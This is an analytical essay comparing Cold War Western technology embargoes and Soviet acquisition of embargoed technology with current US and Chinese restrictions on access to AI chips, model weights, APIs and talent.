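# Cold War technology embargoes and what they suggest about US and Chinese restrictions on access to AI

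## How the Western embargo worked, and what can be restricted in AI

The United States and China each restrict, or propose to restrict, the other's access to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 the US government has limited sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and in June 2026 it used an export-control order to cut off access to models already running as online services. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on exports of Chinese AI. Both governments also bar some uses of the other country's AI at home. Most of these measures are export controls, which require government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign countries or people. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China, in the longest trial of such controls against a rival great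 power.

### How an export control works

Officials start from a control list that describes items by their technical specifications, for example computers above a certain speed or machine tools above a certain precision. A firm that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence. The licensing office then considers the item, who will receive it (the end user) and what the buyer means to do with it (the end use). It usually also considers foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent from a supplier outside the controls. If the buyer could, refusing the licence makes the exporter lose a sale but does very little to hinder the target.

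Most disputes over what to restrict concern dual-use technology rather than weapons, because the same jet engine or computer can have civilian or military uses. Governments can also list buyers instead of goods. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign firms, institutes and individuals that need a licence to receive American products.

A licence for a sale to France achieves little if the French buyer can resell to Moscow. By January 1950 the US Commerce Department controlled exports of selected strategic goods to all destinations, including friendly ones, according to the State Department cable *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices*. US law also applies to goods after the sale. A French firm that wanted to re-export an item bought under an American licence had to apply to Washington for a new one. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*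 that only the United States, of the 17 countries that eventually joined the Western embargo, imposed such re-export controls. Extraterritorial controls go further, because a country applies them to goods or firms in another country that use its technology. The American version, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, dates from 1959 and covers foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.

Knowledge is harder to stop at a border than goods are, so controls also cover drawings, software and training. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). An engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague in a California laboratory may need the same licence as a company that sends the drawings abroad.

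### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

In June 1947 the US government was still offering the Soviet Union a place in the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for European recovery. By 1949 the mood had changed. Congress had kept extending its wartime export powers, but that year it replaced them with the Export Control Act, according to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies. Soviet buyers could have avoided American controls by buying from Western Europe, so in November 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the same technology, stayed out to protect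 their neutrality but cooperated informally, though not very predictably.

Much of what outsiders know about CoCom's procedures comes from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members probably never wrote down their founding agreement. No government had a legal duty to attend or to follow its decisions. Secrecy helped hold the group together, since publicity might have forced some members to leave because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws. West German officials told the agency's researchers that CoCom would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal organisation.

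American aid held the embargo together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, Washington could stop aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat lost most of its force, though members still found the coordinating committee useful.

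CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Nearly all the disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell items in the top grade without special permission. They could sell items in the middle grade up to a fixed quantity, and items in the lowest grade freely as long as they monitored the end use and reported the sale. Members reviewed the lists every few years, and every change required unanimous agreement.

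Exceptions also required unanimous approval. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government, which took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. The other members were supposed to answer within 18 days, and they almost always said yes. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The United States also submitted roughly half of all the exceptions that CoCom approved, mainly because its firms led the world in computers and computers dominated the requests. It was also the slowest member to answer requests. The Office of Technology Assessment found allied officials and businessmen divided on whether Washington was stalling to help American competitors or was just delayed by its own interagency reviews.

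CoCom could not punish anyone. Each member prosecuted violators under its own law, as vigorously as it chose, and governments dealt with one another's lapses privately. A member could declare a "national interest exception" and export goods despite the others' objections, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, a government with an awkward case bypassed the committee. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it raised the sale directly with other governments at the top political level.

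The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's purpose, and in November 1993 its 17 members agreed to close it on 31 March 1994. They kept its lists in force nationally while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which started work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia. CoCom had a target, and each member could veto any other member's sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps a common list, but it describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states", and each government decides for itself what to license. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a scholarly comparison of CoCom with current US controls on China, describes it as essentially a forum for exchanging information. Russia has since obstructed updates to the list as a member. China never joined, and the members never agreed to treat it as a target. When Washington decided to restrict Chinese access to advanced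 chips, it therefore had no equivalent of CoCom to work through, and it built its controls alone or with a few allies at a time.

### Why the lists grew

American officials have described their recent controls on China as a high fence around a small yard. Cold War officials wanted a small yard too, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and theirs expanded anyway, for reasons that had to do with the nature of the technology, the use of controls as a diplomatic weapon, and domestic politics. The history bears this out only in part. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, estimated the length of CoCom's embargo list from published national lists and private interviews:

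| Date of list | Items |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

CoCom's list more than tripled in length during the Korean War and shrank afterward, partly because European members pressed to cut it to a minimum. Its length hardly changed for the next two decades. Counting entries is a crude measure, since one entry on computers may matter more than 20 on chemicals, but it suggests that allies with a veto can keep a list from growing for a long time. The evidence that control lists keep growing comes mostly from the mid-1970s onward, and more from the American list, which was always longer, than from CoCom's.

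The turning point in thinking about export controls was a 1976 report to the Pentagon, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually called the Bucy Report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chip maker Texas Instruments. His task force studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors, and its four subcommittees independently reached much the same conclusion, that a country gains more from learning to design and manufacture a product than from buying it, because it can build further advances on that knowledge. The task force therefore ranked exports by how much know-how they transferred. The top category was whole packages of design and manufacturing knowledge with teaching included, such as a "turnkey" factory that the seller builds, equips and hands over ready to run. Next came "keystone" equipment, the one special machine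 that completes an otherwise ordinary production line, followed by products sold with detailed instructions for operating or maintaining them. Plain product sales usually transferred little current know-how.

Two of the task force's arguments apply directly to AI. It argued that releasing know-how "is an irreversible decision", because nobody can take the knowledge back or control its use. It also told the Pentagon not to rely on buyers' promises about how they would use know-how or manufacturing equipment, since a buyer who can make a product can make it for any purpose.

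Bucy and his colleagues wanted to shorten the list as well as sharpen it, by dropping controls on products without direct military significance so that officials could concentrate on the rest. But officials added controls more readily than they removed them. The Defense Department drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering 15 broad fields, from computer networking to directed energy, and then pressed CoCom to follow. Because the same know-how serves civilian and military production, controls on it have no natural boundary. Their report had argued that even commercial computers deserved control, because using them widely would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. In the 1980s the department was still defending controls on personal computers that, as the *Economist* remarked, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

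Crises pushed in the same direction. When the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some of its troops rode in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western firms had helped equip with machinery that officials had classed as non-strategic. According to the National Academies, the United States then persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions. It also urged them to tighten controls on ordinary computers. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export licences to respond to Soviet conduct unrelated to technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. In July 1978 Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell the Soviet Union a computer, then reversed his decision the following April, which baffled West German officials. The allies had accepted a military embargo and resented being drawn into a broader one.

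The remaining pressure came from Congress, where members who disliked détente, the easing of relations with Moscow in the 1970s, looked for cases in which Western trade had helped the Soviet military, and publicised the trucks. An official who approved the sale of goods that later turned up in Afghanistan could expect a hearing, while refusing a harmless sale would bring, at worst, a complaint from an exporter. Officials therefore seem to have had little reason to propose taking an item off the list.

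### What the Soviet Union could withhold

The embargo ran almost entirely in one direction. The Soviet Union sold few manufactured goods that the West needed, and its computers rarely left the Eastern bloc. But it did supply manganese and chromium, which American steelmakers needed. Both metals came up as imports from Russia in President Truman's cabinet in March 1948, the month Washington began to restrict industrial exports to the Soviet Union, according to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, March 26, 1948* (1948).

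That December the Soviet export agency told American importers that they would receive only token shipments of manganese the following year. *Russian Manganese and the American Market* (1951) reports that Soviet deliveries fell from 385,000 long tons in 1948, or 34 per cent of US imports, to 73,000 in 1949, or 5 per cent, and to under 3 per cent in 1950. The agency cited rising demand at home, but Americans in the trade did not believe it. *America Permits Export of Oil Plant to Soviet* (1949), a New York dispatch in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star, described an "unofficial embargo" on manganese and chrome ore in retaliation for the machinery ban. The timing fits retaliation, though no Soviet statement confirms it. The chromium cut is less well documented. The newspaper describes it as already in force in 1949, while *Chromium* (1963), a background note for NATO's economic advisers,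 dates it to 1950 and says shipments resumed in 1958.

The Soviet restriction failed as a weapon. The manganese percentages imply that total American imports rose from about 1.1 million tons to about 1.5 million in 1949, so other suppliers more than filled the gap within a year. By late 1953 Soviet sellers were again offering manganese to American buyers. After the restriction, Washington treated dependence on foreign ores as a general problem and spent heavily on it. The historian Duncan Money writes in Time that the US government paid for mines, railways and dams abroad in the 1950s and bought so much metal that later administrations had to sell off the surplus. By 1960 the chrome stockpile alone would have covered more than three years of American consumption.

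The episode is a weak guide to China, which has far more to withhold. Galeev and Sastry list China's hold on rare earth minerals, and its position in export markets generally, among the main differences between the current contest and the Cold War.

### What a government can restrict in AI

CoCom's embargo mostly covered machines. AI reaches users in several forms, which differ greatly in what the supplier can take back after delivery.

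Chips are the most familiar case, since they are physical goods that pass through ports. A supplier cannot recall a chip once it has left, but it can refuse to send more and can withhold software updates, spare parts and repairs, so the buyer's stock ages while everyone else's improves. Continuing service matters even more for the machines that make chips. In 2025 US officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop engineers from Tokyo Electron and ASML, which make such machines, from maintaining equipment already installed in Chinese factories. Governments have difficulty tracking where the goods are. Galeev and Sastry cite a complaint by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird that the US export control agency does not know where exported AI chips end up, and they favour a registry to track them. A Chinese company can also rent computing power in a third country without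 importing anything, though the data centre's owner can end the rental at any time.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Weights are expensive to produce but take up little space. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own computers. Once the weights are public, no one can recall them. The developer can change the licence for the next version, or decline to publish it, but existing copies will still work, and their holders can modify them and pass them on.

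Bucy's point about irreversible release applies especially clearly to model weights, and the exporter is in a worse position because a copied model works as well as the original on the day it arrives. Know-how in the 1970s needed a skilled recipient, and the task force noted that its details were "hard earned and hard learned". The recipient of a copied model may still lack the knowledge to train a better one. In that respect weights are like a finished product, except that the buyer can duplicate them without a factory.

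The weights of a closed model, by contrast, stay on the provider's computers. The customer's software sends requests over the internet through an application programming interface, or API, and receives only the answers. The provider can therefore end access in minutes, by cancelling an account or blocking a whole country, and restore it just as fast. CoCom officials had no comparable power, because a Soviet factory that got hold of an American computer kept it, whatever Washington decided afterwards. A customer cut off from an API keeps only the answers already received, though a rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The provider also has to know who the customer is, which is difficult when requests come through a reseller or a subsidiary abroad.

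The ease of withdrawing API access also hurts the exporter in the longer run. A foreign business that builds on an API knows that another government can switch it off, so it has a reason to prefer weights that it can download and keep. Cutting off access once does the exporter little harm, but each cutoff probably makes future customers warier.

Research and staff come closest to what worried the Bucy task force. Governments cannot recall a published paper or a published model. People who developed unpublished methods take that knowledge with them when they move, but a government can try to restrict those people through visas, deemed-export licences or limits on where its own citizens may work. These measures can stop engineers from teaching others, which the task force considered the most effective channel of transfer. The Soviet Union attracted very few Western computer engineers, but Chinese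 recruiters have hired specialists from ASML and from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Galeev and Sastry conclude that a realistic system of controls has to include keeping talent at home.

A government can also ban the use of foreign models inside its own borders. This import restriction denies the rival customers, data and influence rather than technology. American politicians have made such arguments about Lenovo computers, TikTok and the modules that connect household appliances to the internet. The government imposing the ban can lift it at any time. How well it can enforce the ban depends on the form of the model. Officials can block a foreign online service at the network, but an open-weight model that a local firm has already downloaded may be built into a domestic product without inspectors noticing. A ban on foreign services also leaves fewer domestic users exposed if the foreign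 supplier later cuts them off.

Historians and policy analysts still disagree about whether CoCom worked. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", in an essay largely about evasion. *Hard Then, Harder Now* is more doubtful, and gives more weight to the failings of the Soviet economy than to the embargo. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The question is hard to settle partly because "worked" covers several outcomes, and an embargo can do well on one and badly on another. It is more useful to ask four questions about each case: How much of the technology leaked? How well did the target copy it, including producing it and improving on it? Did the allies keep to the agreed controls? How much did the controls harm the country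 that imposed them?

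## How the Soviet Union obtained embargoed technology

The Soviet Union acquired Western technology through a planned state programme with order lists, a budget and annual reports. A few American officials suspected this in the 1970s but had no proof until 1981. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a colonel in the KGB, the Soviet security service, began working for French intelligence under the code name "Farewell". He was an engineer who evaluated the technical material that KGB officers sent home. He had earlier served in Paris, where a Frenchman linked to the counter-espionage service helped him hide an incident from his superiors (Oleson, *Farewell Dossier*, 2024).

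Vetrov, code-named Farewell, photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which named more than 200 technology officers posted abroad and gave leads to more than 100 of their recruits. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981, and France then shared the documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints the CIA's first public account of the Soviet effort, from April 1982. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of Vetrov's material in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Gus Weiss, one of the White House officials who read the material, later described it in *Duping the Soviets*.

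### From request to delivery

An order usually began with engineers in one of 12 industrial ministries, who read Western technical literature and asked for particular documents or machines. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development, turned their requests into a list. Each entry gave the item's priority and maximum cost, the ministry that wanted it and the service that should get it. Some entries also named the Western employee who had it.

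In the late 1970s, for example, three ministries jointly asked for memory components for a cruise-missile computer. The commission gave the request its top priority, capped the cost at 170,000 rubles and assigned it to the KGB. A few years later it authorised up to 4.5 million rubles for an American memory-chip tester, which Soviet engineers received and copied. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the commission's annual fund for such purchases at half a billion rubles, or about $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

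Within the KGB, Directorate T did this work. It had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, where they usually posed as science attachés or trade officials. Weiss dates the directorate to 1970, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates it to 1963. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad and expected all of them to collect technical material. It probably met at least twice as many requests from the ministries that built missiles, radars and nuclear weapons as the KGB did.

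East European intelligence services also collected technology for Moscow, in return for weapons and economic favours. Their officers attracted less suspicion than Soviet officers and could travel more freely in some countries. William Bell, a radar engineer at the American firm Hughes Aircraft who was short of money, befriended a neighbour who was both vice-president of a Polish-owned machinery importer and a Polish intelligence officer. Over three years the neighbour paid Bell $110,000 for film of more than 20 classified reports on American weapons.

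Spies mostly supplied documents and single samples. To equip whole factories, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a second programme that bought production machinery in quantity, usually through Western middlemen. Working for a fee or commission, these traders found the goods, set up front companies and arranged the shipping themselves. Soviet officials often made the deals in Moscow, so they ran little legal risk. By 1985 American analysts had identified more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries.

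Richard Mueller, a West German trader, once controlled more than 75 firms. In 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it reached the Soviet Union. Other goods left the United States with a licence for a CoCom country, passed through a customs-free zone there without formally entering the country, and continued to the Soviet bloc through neutral Austria or Sweden. Customs officers rarely opened such shipments without strong evidence of a crime, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter by a panel that reviewed the American intelligence in the mid-1980s. Smugglers have since moved AI chips through third countries in much the same way.

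Soviet collectors got most of their documents legally. They obtained roughly 100,000 a year, of which about 90 per cent were unclassified, including NASA studies that helped Soviet engineers design their own space shuttle. They also had legal access through the official exchanges that détente had opened. Weiss writes that about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industries once got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

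Many Soviet purchases had obvious military value. The Soviet Union bought two huge floating drydocks from the West, officially for civilian use, and sent one to its Pacific fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern fleet in 1981. According to the CIA report in the Congressional Research Service reprint, no other dock in either fleet could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers, and no Soviet shipyard could have built such docks without major alterations.

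The Farewell documents also showed American officials which items the Soviet Union wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the director of the CIA that the agency supply some of these items itself, in versions that would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss's claim that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover" seems too strong, at least for purchases through middlemen. In July 1986 American investigators uncovered another large diversion, of computers and related equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, which had gone through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria.

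### How much leaked

American figures on leakage come largely from Soviet data that reached the West. The data came from the Military-Industrial Commission's annual reports on what each ministry had received and how much money it had saved. From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. American analysts expected the total for the next five years to exceed 5,000.

Estimates of the collectors' success rate vary with how requests are counted. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them. The National Academies panel put the share fully met between 1976 and 1980 at half. Weiss puts it at two-thirds to three-quarters, but he counts only the requests given to Directorate T's officers. The estimates probably differ partly because unmet requests stayed on the list, so collectors eventually met a larger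 share than they did in any one year.

John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, gave the best-known figure in 1982, when he said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. The later documents are roughly consistent with this. They show that the Soviet and East European services met 60 to 70 per cent of all fulfilled requests, and about 90 per cent of the small group that Soviet officials considered most significant. But McMahon's figure, as quoted at length in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, includes material that officers acquired "either overtly or through typical James Bond operations", so the share they stole must have been smaller than 75 per cent.

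The most alarming estimate, from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, was that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985, largely because Soviet buyers had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment. Its report doesn't show a calculation for these figures. Analysts could learn from Soviet documents which machines had arrived, but the documents were less useful for measuring the lead in years, which depends on whether one compares each side's best chips or the chips its factories could reliably produce in quantity.

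Other informed observers estimated a wider gap. The National Academies panel, writing about two years later, put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not think it was catching up. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had trailed by 15 years. The Soviet Union certainly obtained embargoed equipment, but how much this narrowed the gap is much less certain and depends on how well Soviet factories used it.

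People on both sides had reasons to exaggerate. KGB officers wanted to impress their superiors, so the National Academies panel advised caution about the Farewell papers. Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they credited to foreign technology. But because the totals omitted capital costs, American analysts thought them conservative.

Even at face value, the recorded savings were modest. They came to at least 1.4 billion rubles on selected projects from 1976 to 1980, when the commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases. The programme did not necessarily lose money, because the commission may not have spent the whole fund and savings were recorded for only some of what it acquired. The time saved was probably the larger benefit. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved their designers about five years.

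The US Defense Department wanted stricter export controls and larger budgets, and reports of massive technology leakage supported both. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger released the 1985 report without saying who had prepared it. Robert Gates, who headed analysis at the CIA, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that the agency had. He sent early copies to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and to a Senate aide, remarking that they might find "the graphics and style familiar". Senator William Armstrong complained that the US economy was "groaning under the strain of financing two military budgets", according to *Moscow's Technology Parasites* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Defense Department also commissioned a study of what the leakage had saved Moscow and cost the West, but the National Academies panel and the experts it consulted found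 the study's methods and conclusions unconvincing.

### The Bryant grinders

In 1972 the US government licensed an American firm, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines that grind very small, precise ball bearings. These bearings are used in the gyroscopes and accelerometers that guide missiles, and in many civilian products. The government had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961 because of their military use.

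*Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the fullest account of the decision but does not name the firm. Four months before the approval, a committee of officials from the interested departments unanimously recommended refusal. They knew that foreign firms made comparable machines and that the United States had recently tried and failed to get CoCom to restrict such machines. They also expected the machines to relieve Soviet military shortages. Their recommendation reached the White House just before President Nixon left for Moscow.

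Nixon's administration did not adopt it. After he returned, officials reopened the case on the grounds that the Soviet Union could buy equivalent machines elsewhere. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer, where he watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection, without considering whether the Swiss might agree not to sell. The committee reversed its advice "without much discussion", and Commerce soon issued the licences. The GAO noted that this reasoning contradicted Nixon's policy, which did not allow foreign availability to justify an export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

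Soviet missiles became much more accurate over the following decade, and critics blamed the grinders. The CIA's 1982 report, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, partly supports them. It concludes that Western technology almost certainly sped up the improvement, and that the grinders let Soviet factories make precision bearings in volume sooner than they could have alone.

The same report contains the best arguments against blaming Bryant. A few such grinders, American or foreign, would have made all the bearings the missile designers needed, and several other countries sold similar but slower ones. Soviet factories could probably also have used their own machines, working slowly and throwing away an abnormally large share of the output. Missile production needs few bearings compared with car production, so a military buyer can tolerate waste that would ruin a commercial manufacturer.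 The sale probably saved the Soviet Union time and money, but it is hard to argue that refusing it would have kept Soviet missiles inaccurate.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the propeller case, the Japanese toolmaker Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines whose sale CoCom plainly prohibited. Soviet buyers wanted the machines to cut large, smoothly curved propeller blades, since a more exact blade makes less noise in the water. Toshiba Machine, which was 50.1 per cent owned by the electronics company Toshiba, had turned the buyers down before. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. The French government later said those machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway.

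Toshiba Machine sold through the trading house Itochu and a smaller firm, Wako. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the numerical controls, the computers that steer the cutting tool. The best machines could move along nine axes at once. The Japanese sellers knew they could not get a licence for such a machine, so they described it in the export application as a large vertical lathe, a much simpler tool, and attached a signed contract as evidence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which handled Japan's export licences, did not notice the deception. Between December 1982 and 1984 the sellers delivered eight machines, four with nine axes and four with five, to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, and then supplied modified software.

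By the end of 1986 the US government had learned of Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union from Hitori Kumagai, an employee of Wako, rather than through customs checks or intelligence work. The Pentagon investigated and gave its findings to the Japanese government in March 1987. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine the next month and arrested two of its executives in May. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave both men suspended prison sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000.

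The political penalties were far heavier. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although the parent company had not made the sale, and Japan's trade minister flew to Washington to apologise. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers outside the Capitol and called for a ban on everything the group made. Toshiba ran one of the largest lobbying campaigns Washington had seen, arguing that the parent and its subsidiary were separate companies. Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period.

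The Pentagon concluded that the machines had contributed to the recent, rapid quieting of Soviet attack submarines. Representative Duncan Hunter went further, saying that American submarines could now detect Soviet ones at only half the previous distance and that the navy would need 30 new submarines, at a cost of $30 billion, to compensate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the Soviet submarines with the new propellers as untrackable by NATO's sensors, a much stronger claim than Hunter's.

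Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before Toshiba's machines arrived. The first machine left Japan in December 1982, but the Soviet navy had been putting a markedly quieter class of attack submarine, the Victor III, into service since 1978. Soviet commanders also had an earlier reason to reduce noise. From the late 1960s until 1985 John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold them the keys to coded US messages, from which they probably learned how easily the Americans followed their submarines. Propellers are also only one source of noise, since pumps, gears and turbines make plenty of it. By the early 1980s the GRU had obtained Western acoustic analysers for work on submarine quieting.

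Western machine tools may still have helped to make the Victor III quieter. Norwegian police later found that French five-axis machines with Kongsberg controls had gone to the same shipyard in 1975 and 1976, for use on propellers. If those machines did help, the leak began with France and Norway several years before Toshiba's sales. Toshiba's nine-axis machines probably let the shipyard make good propellers faster and more consistently, but the public evidence is too thin to say by how many decibels they reduced submarine noise.

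### Theft, licences and willing sellers

Bell's reports, Bryant's grinders and Toshiba's milling machines reached the Soviet Union by different routes, but the best-known statistics on leakage mostly lump them together. Senior Western intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that espionage contributed most to Soviet military power, followed by the diversion of controlled goods and then by purchases of uncontrolled ones. Export controls do very little about espionage, because spies bypass the licensing system. The panel therefore rejected Soviet spying successes as a reason for tightening controls on dual-use goods, and wanted intelligence agencies to count theft, diversion and open acquisition separately. KGB and GRU officers did all three, so McMahon's 75 per cent does not show how much leakage better licensing would have prevented.

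The Soviet Union bought some of the technology legally, under licences granted by exporting governments. The GAO examined eight controversial approvals from the 1970s. In seven, officials had recognised the military risk but approved the sale anyway, often because the White House wanted trade to improve relations with Moscow or because a competitor would otherwise have made the sale. In the eighth, nobody noticed that a processor inside oil-exploration equipment could also help to find submarines. A government can stop licensing at any time, but this only prevents future sales. In January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington suspended and then revoked licences for metal-coating technology with uses in jet engines, but the company selling it said it had already handed over all the technical data.

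Willing sellers are harder to stop because the government that wants the embargo often has no authority over them. They care about the risk of getting caught, and the people most likely to catch them work in the same trade. The National Academies panel thought businesspeople who noticed a suspicious new customer could do more to prevent diversion than customs inspections could, and Kumagai's role in the Toshiba case supports that view.

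Tighter rules also pushed some legal trade into illegal channels. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the silicon used to make chips. When Western governments restricted those sales, it bought silicon through middlemen instead. In the 1970s, Polish officials told an American team that they could get any equipment they really wanted despite CoCom, though buying American machines second-hand through another country might cost twice as much.

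## Soviet and East German copies of Western computers and chips

The Soviet Union could smuggle in individual computers, but to get thousands, its factories had to learn to make them. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies rebuilt much of their computer industry around copies of American machines. Their success depended on absorption, the ability to put acquired technology into production, spread it and improve on it. Absorption also bears on the main dispute about CoCom, which is whether the embargo or the Soviet economy kept the East behind.

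### What engineers had to copy

To copy a computer, engineers mainly had to match its instruction set, meaning the basic operations its processor can perform and their numeric codes. A finished program is a long string of these codes, so any machine that responds to each code in the same way can run it, even if the machine's circuits are quite different. The small and large models in IBM's System/360 family, announced in April 1964, shared one instruction set, so customers could move to a bigger machine without rewriting their programs. Rivals could also match the instruction set, as the American firm RCA soon did.

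Chips were harder to copy. Engineers dissolved the casing, photographed the top layer through a microscope, etched that layer away and photographed the next one. They then traced the transistors and wiring, redrew the circuit and made new masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto silicon. But the temperatures, gas mixtures and timing of each production step leave few traces in a finished chip, and a factory that gets them slightly wrong will produce mostly defective chips.

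The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes how Soviet engineers copied Texas Instruments' 7400 series, a widely used family of logic chips. Their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later versions had an extra transistor. Some transistors in these circuits can switch off slowly, and American factories prevented this by adding gold to precisely chosen parts of the chip. Soviet factories probably lacked the precision to do this, so the designers changed the circuit instead. The Soviet chip was about as fast as Texas Instruments' basic chip, but American chips with the extra transistor were almost twice as fast. The CIA estimated that the Soviet production methods involved were five to seven years behind.

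### The Soviet System/360

Soviet engineers built continental Europe's first stored-program electronic computer in 1951, with little foreign help. Goodman (1979) explains in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the industry then fell behind, largely because the people who controlled investment saw little need for computers outside science and engineering. Factories supplied hardly any software or service. Users wrote their own programs, mostly in machine code, and altered the hardware so much that two owners of the same model often could not share a program.

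In 1965 a factory in Penza began producing the Ural-10 series, three compatible machines of Soviet design. They were difficult to program and poorly suited to data processing, and Goodman doubts that the factory ever made more than 1,000. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

Soviet officials seem to have settled on IBM's design gradually. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the American research institute RAND, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five East European countries. In between, some participants argued for a design from within the bloc, partly out of national pride. The East Germans, who were already working on an IBM-compatible machine, wanted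 IBM's architecture because it came with a huge stock of ready-made software, and they prevailed. The new family of computers was called the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials, and more often Ryad, Russian for "series".

The main benefit of copying System/360 was access to its software, on which, by Goodman's account, IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. IBM puts the cost of launching and establishing System/360 at more than $5 billion. The Soviet bloc obtained much of the software legally. Several of its governments bought small and medium-sized System/360s, which came with programs, manuals and the right to join SHARE, a group in which IBM's customers exchanged software. Goodman saw no effective way to withhold this material, and thought a serious attempt would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.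 The CIA found that IBM's technical documents, both published and proprietary, helped the Ryad designers more than the IBM machines they obtained did.

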